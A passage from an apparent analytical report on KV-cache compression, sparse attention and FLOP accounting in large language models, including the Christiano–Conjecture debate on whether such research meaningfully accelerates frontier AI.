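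The first large test had less favorable results. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat compared versions of the method with FP8, a simpler 8-bit format that vLLM already supported. They used models of 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. The table shows their results for two of these, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B.

| Cache format | Tokens that fit in the same memory | Throughput (Llama) | Accuracy kept on reasoning tests (Qwen) | Score for retrieval from long texts (Qwen) |
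|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1× | 100% | 100% | 45.8 |
| FP8 | 2× | about 100% | over 98% | 43.1 |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4× | 75% | over 98% | 43.0 |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | up to 3.4× | 75% | 96% | 42.3 |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | up to 3.7× | 66% | about 20 points lower | 31.2 |

The 3-bit version, which had looked lossless on small models, did badly on hard reasoning and very long texts. All the TurboQuant versions were also slower than an uncompressed cache, because the software has to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before it can use them. Chips can compute with FP8 numbers directly. Kurtić and colleagues recommended FP8 as the default, the 4-bit version for operators short of memory, and no compression for those with plenty.

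The chipmaker AMD then rebuilt the method for its own processors. Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026), in *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, made four changes:

- They replaced the random rotation with a structured one that is faster to compute.
- They used ordinary rounding for the values, which tolerate errors better than the keys.
- In models that use full attention throughout, they left the first and last layers uncompressed.
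- They dropped the second step, which removes the bias, because at 4 bits the model was more accurate without it.

The fourth change matters for theoretical work such as that of Chen and colleagues, because the engineers who prepared TurboQuant for real use removed its second step, which had guaranteed unbiased dot products. Most of the remaining work went into code for particular chips. In one test, AMD's best version reached 95% of the throughput of an uncompressed cache, while the open-source version reached 32%.

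Leaving some layers uncompressed also reduces the saving. In the design that AMD describes for moving caches to slower storage, each token takes 134 bytes per head in each of the 58 compressed layers and 512 bytes in each of the other four. The whole cache therefore shrinks about 3.2-fold, although the compressed layers shrink 3.8-fold.

TurboQuant also helps less with the newest designs. In a hybrid model, it compresses only the full-attention layers, which are 10 of the 40 layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. AMD's version doesn't support models such as Kimi K2.5, whose attention already stores keys and values in a compressed form. As developers build savings into their models, methods that operators add afterwards can save less.

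### What users gained

The clearest benefit for users is shorter waits on busy machines. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated agents that begin with about 25,000 tokens of their own context, add 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per round and get 200 tokens back. With 32 requests running at once, the FP8 caches did not fit in memory, so the system kept deleting caches and reprocessing the same text when conversations resumed.

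| | FP8 cache | 4-bit TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 13.9 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
| Tokens processed per second | 17,536 | 28,539 |
| Share of cache lookups that succeeded | 5.3% | 67.7% |

If the machine costs the same to run in both cases, the higher throughput lowers the cost per token by about 39%. AMD chose a workload that suits the method and found little or no gain when the cache already fitted in memory. Customers pay less only if the operator passes on the savings.

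People who run models on their own computers benefit differently. According to vLLM's documentation for Apple hardware, a model with one billion parameters can handle about 2.5 times as much context in the same memory. The longer context may give these users a new ability, but a model of that size is far from the frontier.

*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the sparse attention built into DeepSeek-V3.2 cut the average cost per token in a text of 128,000 tokens about threefold for prompts and sevenfold for outputs. At OpenRouter's ratio of eight prompt tokens to every output token, a typical customer's saving would be closer to threefold than sevenfold, unless output tokens cost far more to begin with. This form of sparse attention does not shrink the KV cache, so it doesn't let an operator serve more conversations at once.

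### The same software generates rollouts

The main objection is that developers also use serving software to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program like vLLM usually generates the rollouts. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Nvidia that generates them with vLLM or SGLang, another popular serving program. Using 8-bit numbers for the model's calculations and its cache raised rollout throughput by up to 44%. With a statistical correction for the lower precision, the models learned about as well as with 16-bit rollouts.

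At least one developer has stored the cache in FP8 while training models it released. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents with contexts of 131,072 tokens, where the FP8 cache roughly doubled the number of rollouts each copy of the model could work on at once. The developers also tried 8-bit weights and saw no harm, but kept 16-bit weights for the final runs because they couldn't predict the effect over many days of training.

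The Laguna rollouts also weaken the argument from traffic. They consisted of many short model turns separated by long tool results, much like the agent traffic in AMD's test. Training on mathematics may involve short prompts and long answers, but training agents involves processing a lot of input, so a method that helps serve agents is likely to help train them too.

Better scheduling makes cache compression more valuable for training. In the simplest systems, the processor sits partly idle until the longest answer in a batch is finished. Newer systems start another answer whenever one ends, which keeps the processor busy but requires it to read more caches at every step. *KV4-RL* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a model with 4 billion parameters, the newer schedule increased the cache held in memory at an average step 7.8-fold and made each step take 4.5 times as long. Under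 that schedule, compressing the cache sped up generation more than compressing the weights did.

### Which methods escape the objection

Some methods that work well for serving customers can ruin training. A compressed model that gives a customer a slightly different answer does little harm. But in reinforcement learning, small differences between the model that generates the rollouts and the model being trained on them can build up over many updates.

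Two groups of researchers tested this with eviction methods, first without changes and then with corrections for the mismatch. *Sparse-RL* reports an average over seven mathematics tests, and *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Eviction method and model | Full cache | Evicted cache, no correction | Evicted cache, corrected |
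|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, 4 billion parameters (Zhu and colleagues) | 74.5 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| SnapKV, 7 billion parameters (*Sparse-RL*) | 53.1 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| R-KV, 7 billion parameters (*Sparse-RL*) | 53.1 | 45.1 | 51.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had scored 40.4 before training, so training with uncorrected SnapKV made it worse. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by recording which tokens the compressed model could not attend to and hiding the same tokens when training the full model on the text. This requires an extra pass through the model with the full context, which reduces the saving.

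Quantization to 4 bits causes a milder version of the same problem. Park and colleagues found that a model trained on plain 4-bit rollouts scored 5.24 percentage points lower on a mathematics test than one trained on 16-bit rollouts. When they stored the first few tokens, which tend to receive a lot of attention, and the most recent ones in 8 bits, the final models came within half a point of ordinary training on average over six tests.

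The evidence on 8-bit caches conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls them unsafe for reinforcement learning. In its test on a 14-billion-parameter model, the compressed and uncompressed models differed by 7.61 on a measure where the paper's limit was 0.05, and generation was 3% slower with compression. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a difference of only 0.0043, though it used a different training setup and left one layer of the cache at 16 bits. The large gap between these results suggests a problem with the software or settings in the first test, rather than with 8-bit storage in general. The first test also used prompts of only about 700 tokens, so there was little cache to compress and little speed to gain.

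The objection therefore applies to exact faster kernels, because they compute the same attention as before. It also mostly applies to FP8 caches. Eviction and quantization to 4 bits or less avoid it only when developers use them without corrections. All three corrections appeared between January and October 2026, so this exception may not last. TurboQuant probably belongs with the 4-bit methods. It loses accuracy on reasoning tests, which suggests that the plain version would disturb training, but it needs no tuning on sample data, so it is easier to use when the weights keep changing.

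Methods that reuse work between requests have a more lasting advantage in serving, because they depend on the model's weights staying fixed. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (Norgren, 2026) describes a system for uses such as financial trading that adds new data to a model's cache as it arrives, so that later questions get quick answers. An operator might use such a cache for days, but in reinforcement learning every update changes the weights and makes the old caches invalid. Park and colleagues had to rebuild the caches of all unfinished rollouts after each update.

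Even when a method carries over to training, it speeds up training less than generation. Park and colleagues made rollouts 1.80 times as fast, but the whole training cycle only 1.27 times as fast. In the distillation experiments, where a teacher scores a model's answers and the model learns from those scores, the 8-bit cache allowed about 11% more updates per hour.

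## The case that a single paper changes little

A paper may change little even if the method it introduced matters a great deal to the frontier. If another team would have published much the same method three months later, the first paper brought the method's effects forward by only about three months. Counterfactual lead time is how much earlier a result appears than it would have if its authors had not produced it. People who think one more paper on attention changes little expect its lead time to be short.

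### Christiano's argument about human feedback

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Christiano had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer. It also made AI systems more useful and profitable, and critics blamed it for bringing dangerous systems closer.

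Christiano replied that RLHF still mattered little to developers' income, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. RLHF was becoming more important, but "it also becomes increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Inventing a technique speeds up little while the technique is worth little, and by the time it is worth a lot, many developers have a reason to invent it. Christiano added that safety researchers are a small part of the field, and each extra person working on a problem at the same time contributes less than the one before.

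Attention research fits this pattern. More efficient attention saves more compute on longer texts, so as developers moved from single sentences to million-token contexts, more of them had a reason to look for the same savings.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had no benefits either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Similarly, if an attention paper introduces a method only slightly sooner than someone else would have, it does little to hasten dangerous systems and equally little to make AI cheaper for users.

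### Conjecture's reply

The AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano's post three weeks later. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that markets become efficient only when people who have the relevant information compete heavily. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one of them may not have occurred to the others.

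Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and the delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that the labs had often discussed the idea and that it became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on progress.

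Commenters on Christiano's post had a similar dispute about RLHF. One pointed out that, before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system, and its staff came largely from the same group of people. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. If so, it hardly matters that rivals were slow to copy RLHF, because they could have used another method.

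Conjecture adds that small early gains compound, so they have large effects later. It also says that if every alignment researcher argued that someone else would soon have done the same work, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

### Does an early gain compound?

In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah asked Conjecture to write down equations. Suppose capability y grows exponentially, so that y(t) = y₀eᵏᵗ, and a discovery raises it by a fraction g. Then

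(1 + g) · y₀eᵏᵗ = y₀eᵏ⁽ᵗ⁺ˢ⁾, where s = ln(1 + g)/k.

A one-time gain moves the capability curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it today brings every later milestone forward by one year. The same discovery five years from now would also bring the milestones after it forward by one year, so compounding doesn't increase the time saved. Another commenter noticed that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph was about a full doubling.

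Conjecture responded with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows at 20% a year and adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. The sum would be about $12.4 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the discovery's share stays the same. Conjecture said the graph was only an aid to intuition and that nobody understood progress well enough to build a proper model.

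Compounding would matter if growth were faster than exponential, as one commenter suggested. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability y, so that dy/dt = ky², then capability becomes infinite after a finite time, 1/(ky). Raising y by 1% cuts the remaining time by about 1%, so the same percentage gain saves more time if it comes earlier. Growth might look more like this if AI systems speed up AI research, so Conjecture's conclusion could hold even though its graph doesn't support it.

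### Christiano's model

Christiano also asked for numbers and offered a simple model of how much harm safety research does by advancing capabilities, relative to the good it does for safety. The ratio is the product of three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which Christiano put at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. Christiano guessed 10%.
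- C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. Christiano guessed 10.

The harm is then between 1% and 10% of the benefit. Christiano's estimate was closer to 1%, because capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward powerful AI. Other contributors include faster chips, experience with products and training new researchers.

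Christiano thought that many safety researchers would dispute B most, as they put it closer to 1, or even 10 for good alignment work.

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

*Harm as a share of the safety benefit, with C = 10.*

This reassurance doesn't apply to attention research. Work on more efficient attention is usually capabilities work, so B is close to 1 and there is little or no safety benefit to offset the harm. Shah said more generally, in the same discussion, that the inevitability argument shows only that the harm is small, and that nobody could reasonably use it to advocate pure capabilities work. A researcher with an attention paper would have to weigh a small harm against other kinds of benefits, such as cheaper AI for users.

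### Gradual progress or a later jump

Christiano had another reason not to hold back RLHF. If developers leave a technique unused, people underestimate what AI can do, and capabilities jump when someone applies it. This unused potential is called an overhang. Using the technique early makes progress faster now but slower and smoother later.

In the comments on Conjecture's post, Christiano gave an example in which making AI look one year more advanced today brings the most dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because building faster chips, developing products and training people still take time. Society loses a year now but gets half a year back later. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety work as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out. Christiano did not think they cancelled out in 2023, and judged that faster progress had probably been harmful on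 balance since around GPT-3.

Conjecture answered that removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, which also brings later discoveries forward. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, reported data suggesting that past large advances in AI and other technologies had no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, an early gain is permanent, and society does not regain the lost time through slower progress later. But the commenter called the work very preliminary, with limited data and no rigorous statistics.

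The risk of a jump from a new attention method depends on how quickly developers can adopt it. A late discovery in cache compression could reach many already trained models almost at once, as TurboQuant's quick addition to vLLM suggests. Sparse attention that a model has to learn in training spreads more slowly. The overhang argument is therefore a better reason to publish compression methods, which mostly lower costs, than to publish new architectures.

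### Two sparse-attention papers on one day

Attention research offers an example of simultaneous discovery. On 18 February 2025, two Chinese companies released papers on sparse attention, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Unveil New Attention Mechanisms* (2025). *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presented DeepSeek's design, and *MoBA* (2025) came from Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

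Both designs divide the earlier text into blocks and let each query attend only to the blocks that look relevant. DeepSeek's version works as follows:

1. A small learned network condenses the keys of each block into one key, and the values into one value.
2. The model compares the query with the condensed keys. The resulting weights give a coarse summary of the whole text and also show which blocks matter most.
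3. The model applies ordinary attention to the individual tokens in the highest-scoring blocks.
4. It also applies ordinary attention to a window of the most recent tokens.
5. Learned gates decide how much the summary, the selected blocks and the recent window each contribute to the output.

Moonshot took the idea for MoBA from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. MoBA's router sends each query to a few blocks of text.

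The components of the method were already public. Yuan and colleagues cite several methods from 2024 that selected blocks of the KV cache in models that had already been trained. Their new step was to train the model with the selection in place. DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way on 260 billion tokens of text, and it matched or beat a version with full attention.

This supports Christiano's view, because if either company had withheld its paper, the other's would still have appeared that day. But it also illustrates Conjecture's complaint about excuses. Each company could truthfully say that its own paper made little difference, yet if both had held back, everyone else would have had to wait for a third team. A short lead time is the right estimate for a researcher whose choice doesn't affect anyone else's, but it is misleading about what would happen if many researchers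 held back.

The two papers were also not perfect substitutes. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* that MoBA lacked an efficient implementation for graphics processors, which held back its adoption. They showed that smaller blocks should make the router more accurate, but small blocks run slowly on these chips. The team, from MIT and Nvidia, wrote a program called FlashMoBA to solve this and published it in November 2025, nine months after the MoBA paper. Without DeepSeek's paper, other developers would have had a similar idea in February but might have waited much of the year for a fast way to use it. On that estimate, DeepSeek's paper was ahead by months rather than days or years.

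The two papers came out on the same day, but the work behind at least one of them may have taken a long time. BestHub's *Inside MoBA*, a reposted summary and so a weak source, dates the start of Moonshot's project to late May 2023, almost 21 months before the paper. The team had to redesign an early version after the model's error rose suddenly in larger training runs. If this account is accurate, the lead was short because a rival had started long before. A company that began only in February 2025 and had neither paper to read could have needed far longer.

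### Ideas that waited for years

Other ideas in attention research spread slowly. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values, whereas in ordinary attention each head has its own. The baseline configuration's 250-gigabyte cache would grow to 4 terabytes if each of 128 query heads had its own set, and shrink to about 31 gigabytes if they all shared one.

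Grouped-query attention, a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values, followed in 2023. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues described both as features of modern architectures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.1-Terminus, uses a multi-query mode for decoding but not for training or prefill.

Sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, has a similar history. *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Zhang, 2026) traces it from two 2020 papers to the company Mistral, which pioneered its use in open models in 2023.

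| Idea | First paper | Later step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 2019 | Grouped-query attention, 2023 | 4 years |
| Sliding-window attention | 2020 | Mistral's first model, 2023 | 3 years |
| MoBA | February 2025 | FlashMoBA, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Native Sparse Attention | February 2025 | DeepSeek Sparse Attention, September 2025 | 7 months |

The last gap overstates the speed of adoption, because DeepSeek was building on its own work. Crouse (2025), in *DeepSeek Debuts Sparse Attention for Faster, More Efficient AI*, reported that the company introduced the September version as an experiment. Other developers took longer. Zhang lists GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as a follower of DeepSeek's design, and notes that MiniMax had launched its own sparse attention by June 2026. In November 2026, *LeanSparse* (2026) described models trained with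 sparse attention as a family, citing both papers from February 2025.

Slow adoption can support either side. If developers overlooked a valuable idea for years, the market was as inefficient as Conjecture says, and nobody could rely on a quick rediscovery. But if the idea was of little use at first, publishing it two years later might have led to the same models at the same time. The second explanation fits multi-query attention fairly well, because it reduces memory traffic during decoding, and in 2019 few companies were generating long texts for large numbers of users.

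Conjecture also makes an exception to its argument about markets when competition is heavy, as it now is in attention research. Zhang describes a price war among model providers in which the cost of running a model can determine whether a business survives. Companies under that pressure have good reason to look for savings and copy any they find.

The pressure is much weaker for theoretical work such as Chen and colleagues' bounds on streaming attention. A tighter bound doesn't directly lower anyone's bill, so fewer people are likely to be looking for it, and it could have taken others years to find. Even so, the effect on the frontier could be small, because engineers who want a streaming method can already use SubGen or one of the many other ways to compress the cache.

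### Rediscovery by AI systems

AI systems now do much of the research at leading labs, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities they need for it are improving fast. This should make a rediscovery come sooner, but how much sooner depends on which part of the work would have caused the delay.

Writing fast attention code is a good task for an AI system because a program can check the output against that of a slower, correct version and measure the speed. The system can therefore try many variants without waiting for a person. With such a system, the nine months between MoBA and FlashMoBA might have been much shorter, though part of that time went into working out why small blocks help.

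Testing whether a new design works in a large model is slower. Even if an AI system proposes designs quickly, someone still has to train models with them, as DeepSeek did on 260 billion tokens. Some failures appear only at scale. Moonshot's early version sped up models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters but became unstable in larger ones. AI systems can save time by choosing better experiments and finding the causes of failures sooner, but they can't skip the training runs. Lead times should therefore fall most for kernels and compression methods, and least for new architectures.

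AI systems can also implement a published method sooner, so its effects arrive earlier. But if rivals would have found the method within two months anyway, publication still saves them at most two months. Some rivals may benefit more than others. A lab with strong internal models might rediscover the method in weeks, or already have it in secret, while a small company might never find it. Publication would then help followers catch up more than it helped the leaders advance.

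## How much of a frontier model's computation is attention

A faster attention method can save no more computation than attention uses. In a large model with ordinary attention, attention takes about 4% of the arithmetic for the short sequences typical of pretraining, but more than 80% for a text of a million tokens. Whether faster attention could speed up frontier AI therefore depends heavily on how much of their work developers do at each sequence length.

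### Counting the operations

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or addition. To process a token, a model uses each parameter about once, multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a running total. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOPs per token, regardless of the token's position in the text.

Attention adds work that depends on the token's position. Suppose the token is at position n, the model has L layers, and the queries of all heads in one layer have d entries in total. In each layer, the model does two things:

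1. It compares the token's queries with n sets of keys. Each comparison takes d multiplications and about d additions, so this step takes 2nd FLOPs.
2. It multiplies n sets of values by their weights and adds them up, which takes another 2nd FLOPs.

Over all layers, this gives

FLOPs for a token at position n ≈ 2N + 4Lnd.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula. The formula leaves out the softmax, which would add less than 1% to the attention term in a model whose heads have 128 entries each. Sharing keys between heads doesn't change the attention term, because the model still compares queries with keys separately for each query head.

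Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. According to *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, both for the parameters and for attention, so training triples both and leaves attention's share unchanged. Attention's share is lower for a whole sequence than for its last token, because the average token has only half the sequence before it.

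### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is well behind today's best models, but Meta published its design, and it uses ordinary attention in every layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers and 128 query heads. Each head has 128 entries, so d = 128 × 128 = 16,384. Processing one token takes 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion FLOPs for the parameters, plus 4 × 126 × 16,384 ≈ 8.26 million FLOPs for attention for each token it attends to.

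| Position of the token | Parameters (billion FLOPs) | Attention (billion FLOPs) | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 810 | 68 | 8% |
| 32,768 | 810 | 271 | 25% |
| 98,000 | 810 | 809 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 810 | 1,082 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 810 | 8,258 | 91% |

In smaller models, attention reaches half of the arithmetic at shorter lengths. The two terms are equal when n = N/(2Ld), and an ordinary transformer has roughly 12Ld² parameters, so this happens at about 6d tokens, which is longer for wider models. In the 8B version of Llama, where d is 4,096, it happens at about 30,000 tokens. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) finds that attention takes "the vast majority" of FLOPs at 128,000 tokens, which is accurate for small models but less so for the 405B one. Researchers who test a faster attention method on a small model will therefore see a larger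 saving than a frontier lab would get at the same length.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has the same key-value heads as the baseline configuration described earlier, so it stores 4,096 bytes per token. The model's 126 layers together store 516,096 bytes per token. A million tokens therefore take 516 gigabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for the model's weights at the same precision. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) also gives 516 kilobytes per token for this model, but only 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form.

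### Newer designs

Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count towards the 2N term, so with the same attention design, a mixture of experts spends a larger share of its arithmetic on attention than a model that uses all its parameters.

The model in *MiniMax-01* (2025) has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active, in 80 layers with a total attention width of 8,192. If every layer used full attention, attention would take half the arithmetic at 35,000 tokens. MiniMax used full attention in 10 of the layers and linear attention in the rest, so attention doesn't reach half until 280,000 tokens. Moonshot's newer *Kimi K3* has a similar mix, with 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention.

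DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. Roughly half of its attention layers merge tokens in groups of 128 and attend to all the merged entries. The rest merge tokens in groups of 4 and attend to only the 1,024 entries that a small component called an indexer scores highest. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the sizes of these parts, which allow a rough estimate of the computation for the millionth token. The active parameters take 98 billion FLOPs, the indexers about 123 billion, attention in the layers with groups of 128 about 65 billion, and attention to the selected entries about 9 billion.

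| Design | Attention's share at position 8,192 | Position where it reaches half | Share at position 1,000,000 | KV cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8% | 98,000 | 91% | 516 GB |
| MiniMax-01 with ordinary attention throughout | 19% | 35,000 | 97% | 328 GB |
| MiniMax-01 as built | 3% | 280,000 | 78% | 41 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11% | 470,000 | 67% | about 5 GB |

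*The figures for MiniMax-01 assume a 16-bit cache. The shares for DeepSeek-V4-Pro count all operations equally, although its indexers use 4-bit numbers, which chips can process faster.*

Even in a model built for million-token texts, attention takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic at that length. Most of attention's arithmetic goes to finding the tokens worth attending to, because the indexer scores every merged entry in the text. A better search method could therefore save a lot of computation. But the cache is already so small that shrinking it further would free little memory. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in 4 bits, so they take roughly 800 gigabytes, as much as the caches of about 160 conversations of a million tokens each.

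### The overall speedup

If attention accounts for a share s of the work and a new method makes it k times cheaper, the work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law. The 1 − s term is the share of the work that the method doesn't speed up. Even if attention took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − s). The table applies the formula to whole sequences in Llama 3.1 405B.

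| Sequence length | Attention's share, whole sequence | Speedup if attention is 10 times cheaper | Speedup if attention is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 32,768 | 14% | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 131,072 | 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 384,000 | 66% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Meta trained the model mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. This training would have taken about 4% less computation if attention had required none. The actual saving would have been smaller, because Meta packed several documents into each sequence and prevented tokens from attending to other documents. For a mixture of experts like MiniMax-01 with ordinary attention in every layer, the saving at this length would be at most about 12%. These modest savings support the view that more efficient attention does little for pretraining as long as developers keep the sequences short.

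Meta then extended the context with sequences of 131,072 tokens. By the formula, each token took 1.6 times as much arithmetic as in the main stage. Each processor still ran at 380 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with 400 trillion before, so the extra processor time per token came mainly from the extra attention.

The same formula gives a fourfold speedup for million-token sequences when attention takes a tenth of the computation. That would be a good estimate for reading a prompt or training on a sequence of this length. It would be less accurate for a million-token rollout, because memory usually limits decoding speed.

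### When memory decides

Suppose a developer runs Llama 3.1 405B on eight Nvidia B200 processors. The eight together have 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, read 64 terabytes per second and perform 18,000 trillion FLOPs per second, by Singh's figures. To generate the millionth token of one rollout, they have to read 810 gigabytes of weights and 516 gigabytes of cache, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond, so reducing it would save almost no time.

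The speedup formula still works if s is the cache's share of the data the processors read. Here that share is 516/1,326, or 39%, though attention accounts for 91% of the FLOPs. A cache one-tenth the size would make this single rollout 1.5 times as fast.

The developer can gain much more by running several rollouts at once. With the full-size cache, only one rollout of this length fits in memory next to the weights, and the machine generates about 48 tokens per second. With a cache 10 times smaller, 14 fit. The processors read the weights once for all 14, so the machine generates about 585 tokens per second, about 12 times as many. The developer gets more attempts to learn from, but each takes slightly longer than the single rollout did.

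Moonshot's Kimi Linear shows the same effect. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* reports that it generates text 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens, with a cache about a quarter of the usual size, and attributes the extra speed to larger batches.

Larger batches also shorten the context length at which a model reads as much cache as weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, Singh calculates that length as 1.57 million tokens with one conversation in the batch, 49,000 with 32 and about 12,000 with 128. At 12,000 tokens, attention takes only about 11% of the arithmetic. A method that shrinks the cache can therefore speed up generation at lengths where a method that only removes arithmetic would achieve very little.

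Memory limits can affect which model a developer builds, as well as how fast it runs. MiniMax chose the size of its model so that a machine with eight processors and 640 gigabytes of memory could handle more than a million tokens. At 8 bits each, the weights take 456 gigabytes and leave 184. The model's 41-gigabyte cache fits in that space, but with ordinary attention in every layer, the cache would take 328 gigabytes and would not fit. MiniMax would then have needed a smaller model, a shorter context, a more compressed cache or a larger machine.

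Compressing the cache can make arithmetic the limit again. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention performs 16 FLOPs for each byte it reads from the cache, far fewer than the roughly 300 a B200 could perform in the time it takes to read that byte. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all 128 query heads share each merged entry, so attention performs about 455 FLOPs per byte. Reducing arithmetic could therefore speed up attention during generation in a model like this, but a method that only saves memory might not.

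### How long rollouts are

Developers of open models often publish the maximum length of their rollouts or test runs. The last column shows how much of the computation would be attention for a sequence of each length, using the formula for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Published figure | Tokens | Attention's share of FLOPs in Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | Average answer late in training, mathematics | over 20,000 | about 9% |
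| MiniMax-M1 | Longest answer allowed | 80,000 | 29% |
| Laguna | Context in training for agents | 131,072 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Context in reasoning tests at Max effort | 384,000 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Longest context in agent tests | 512,000 | 72% |

Most of these figures are limits, and a typical rollout can be much shorter. In MiniMax-M1, the average answer was about a quarter of the maximum length. DeepSeek can train on million-token rollouts, but its rollouts may usually be shorter.

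The average length can also understate attention's share of the arithmetic, because attention grows with the square of the length. Suppose nine rollouts have 20,000 tokens each and a tenth has 400,000. The average is 58,000 tokens, and if all ten had that length, attention would take 23% of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 405B. With the actual lengths it takes 59%, nearly all of it in the one long rollout. Estimating how much a lab could save therefore requires the whole distribution of lengths.

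### How developers divide their compute

The share of a developer's compute that goes to long sequences also matters. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning run took about 258,000 processor-hours. The further training before it, on 7.5 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, assuming six FLOPs per token for each of the model's 45.9 billion active parameters. That is about 1.4 million processor-hours if MiniMax's processors ran as fast as Meta's did, at 400 trillion FLOPs per second. On that assumption, reinforcement learning accounted for roughly 15% of the two stages' combined processor-hours, and its share would be even smaller with the original pretraining included.

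That was one 2025 run at a company behind the leaders, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their compute now. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share if a developer trains on more tasks, allows longer answers or, like DeepSeek, trains many specialist models before combining them.

The compute used for experiments is harder to add up. To choose the size of its largest model, Meta trained smaller ones with up to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² FLOPs each. The final pretraining run had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so each experiment used less than 0.03% as much. But a lab may run many experiments, and those on reinforcement learning or long contexts can take far more compute than Meta's did. Serving varies just as much, because a short chat and an agent's work on a large program are at opposite ends of the tables above.

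Outsiders can't apply the formula to the leading closed models because their developers keep the number of layers, the attention width and the number of active parameters secret. Some of these models may also already use attention that takes far less computation than Llama's. Estimating the share for a whole company would also require knowing how it divides its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving, and how long the sequences are in each.

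To see how much this division matters, suppose a lab uses Llama's design and does all its work on sequences of either 8,192 or a million tokens. Suppose also that attention comes to need only a tenth as much arithmetic, and that arithmetic is the only limit.

| Share of compute spent on million-token sequences | Attention's share of all compute | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.12 |
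| 50% | 44% | 1.65 |
| 90% | 76% | 3.1 |
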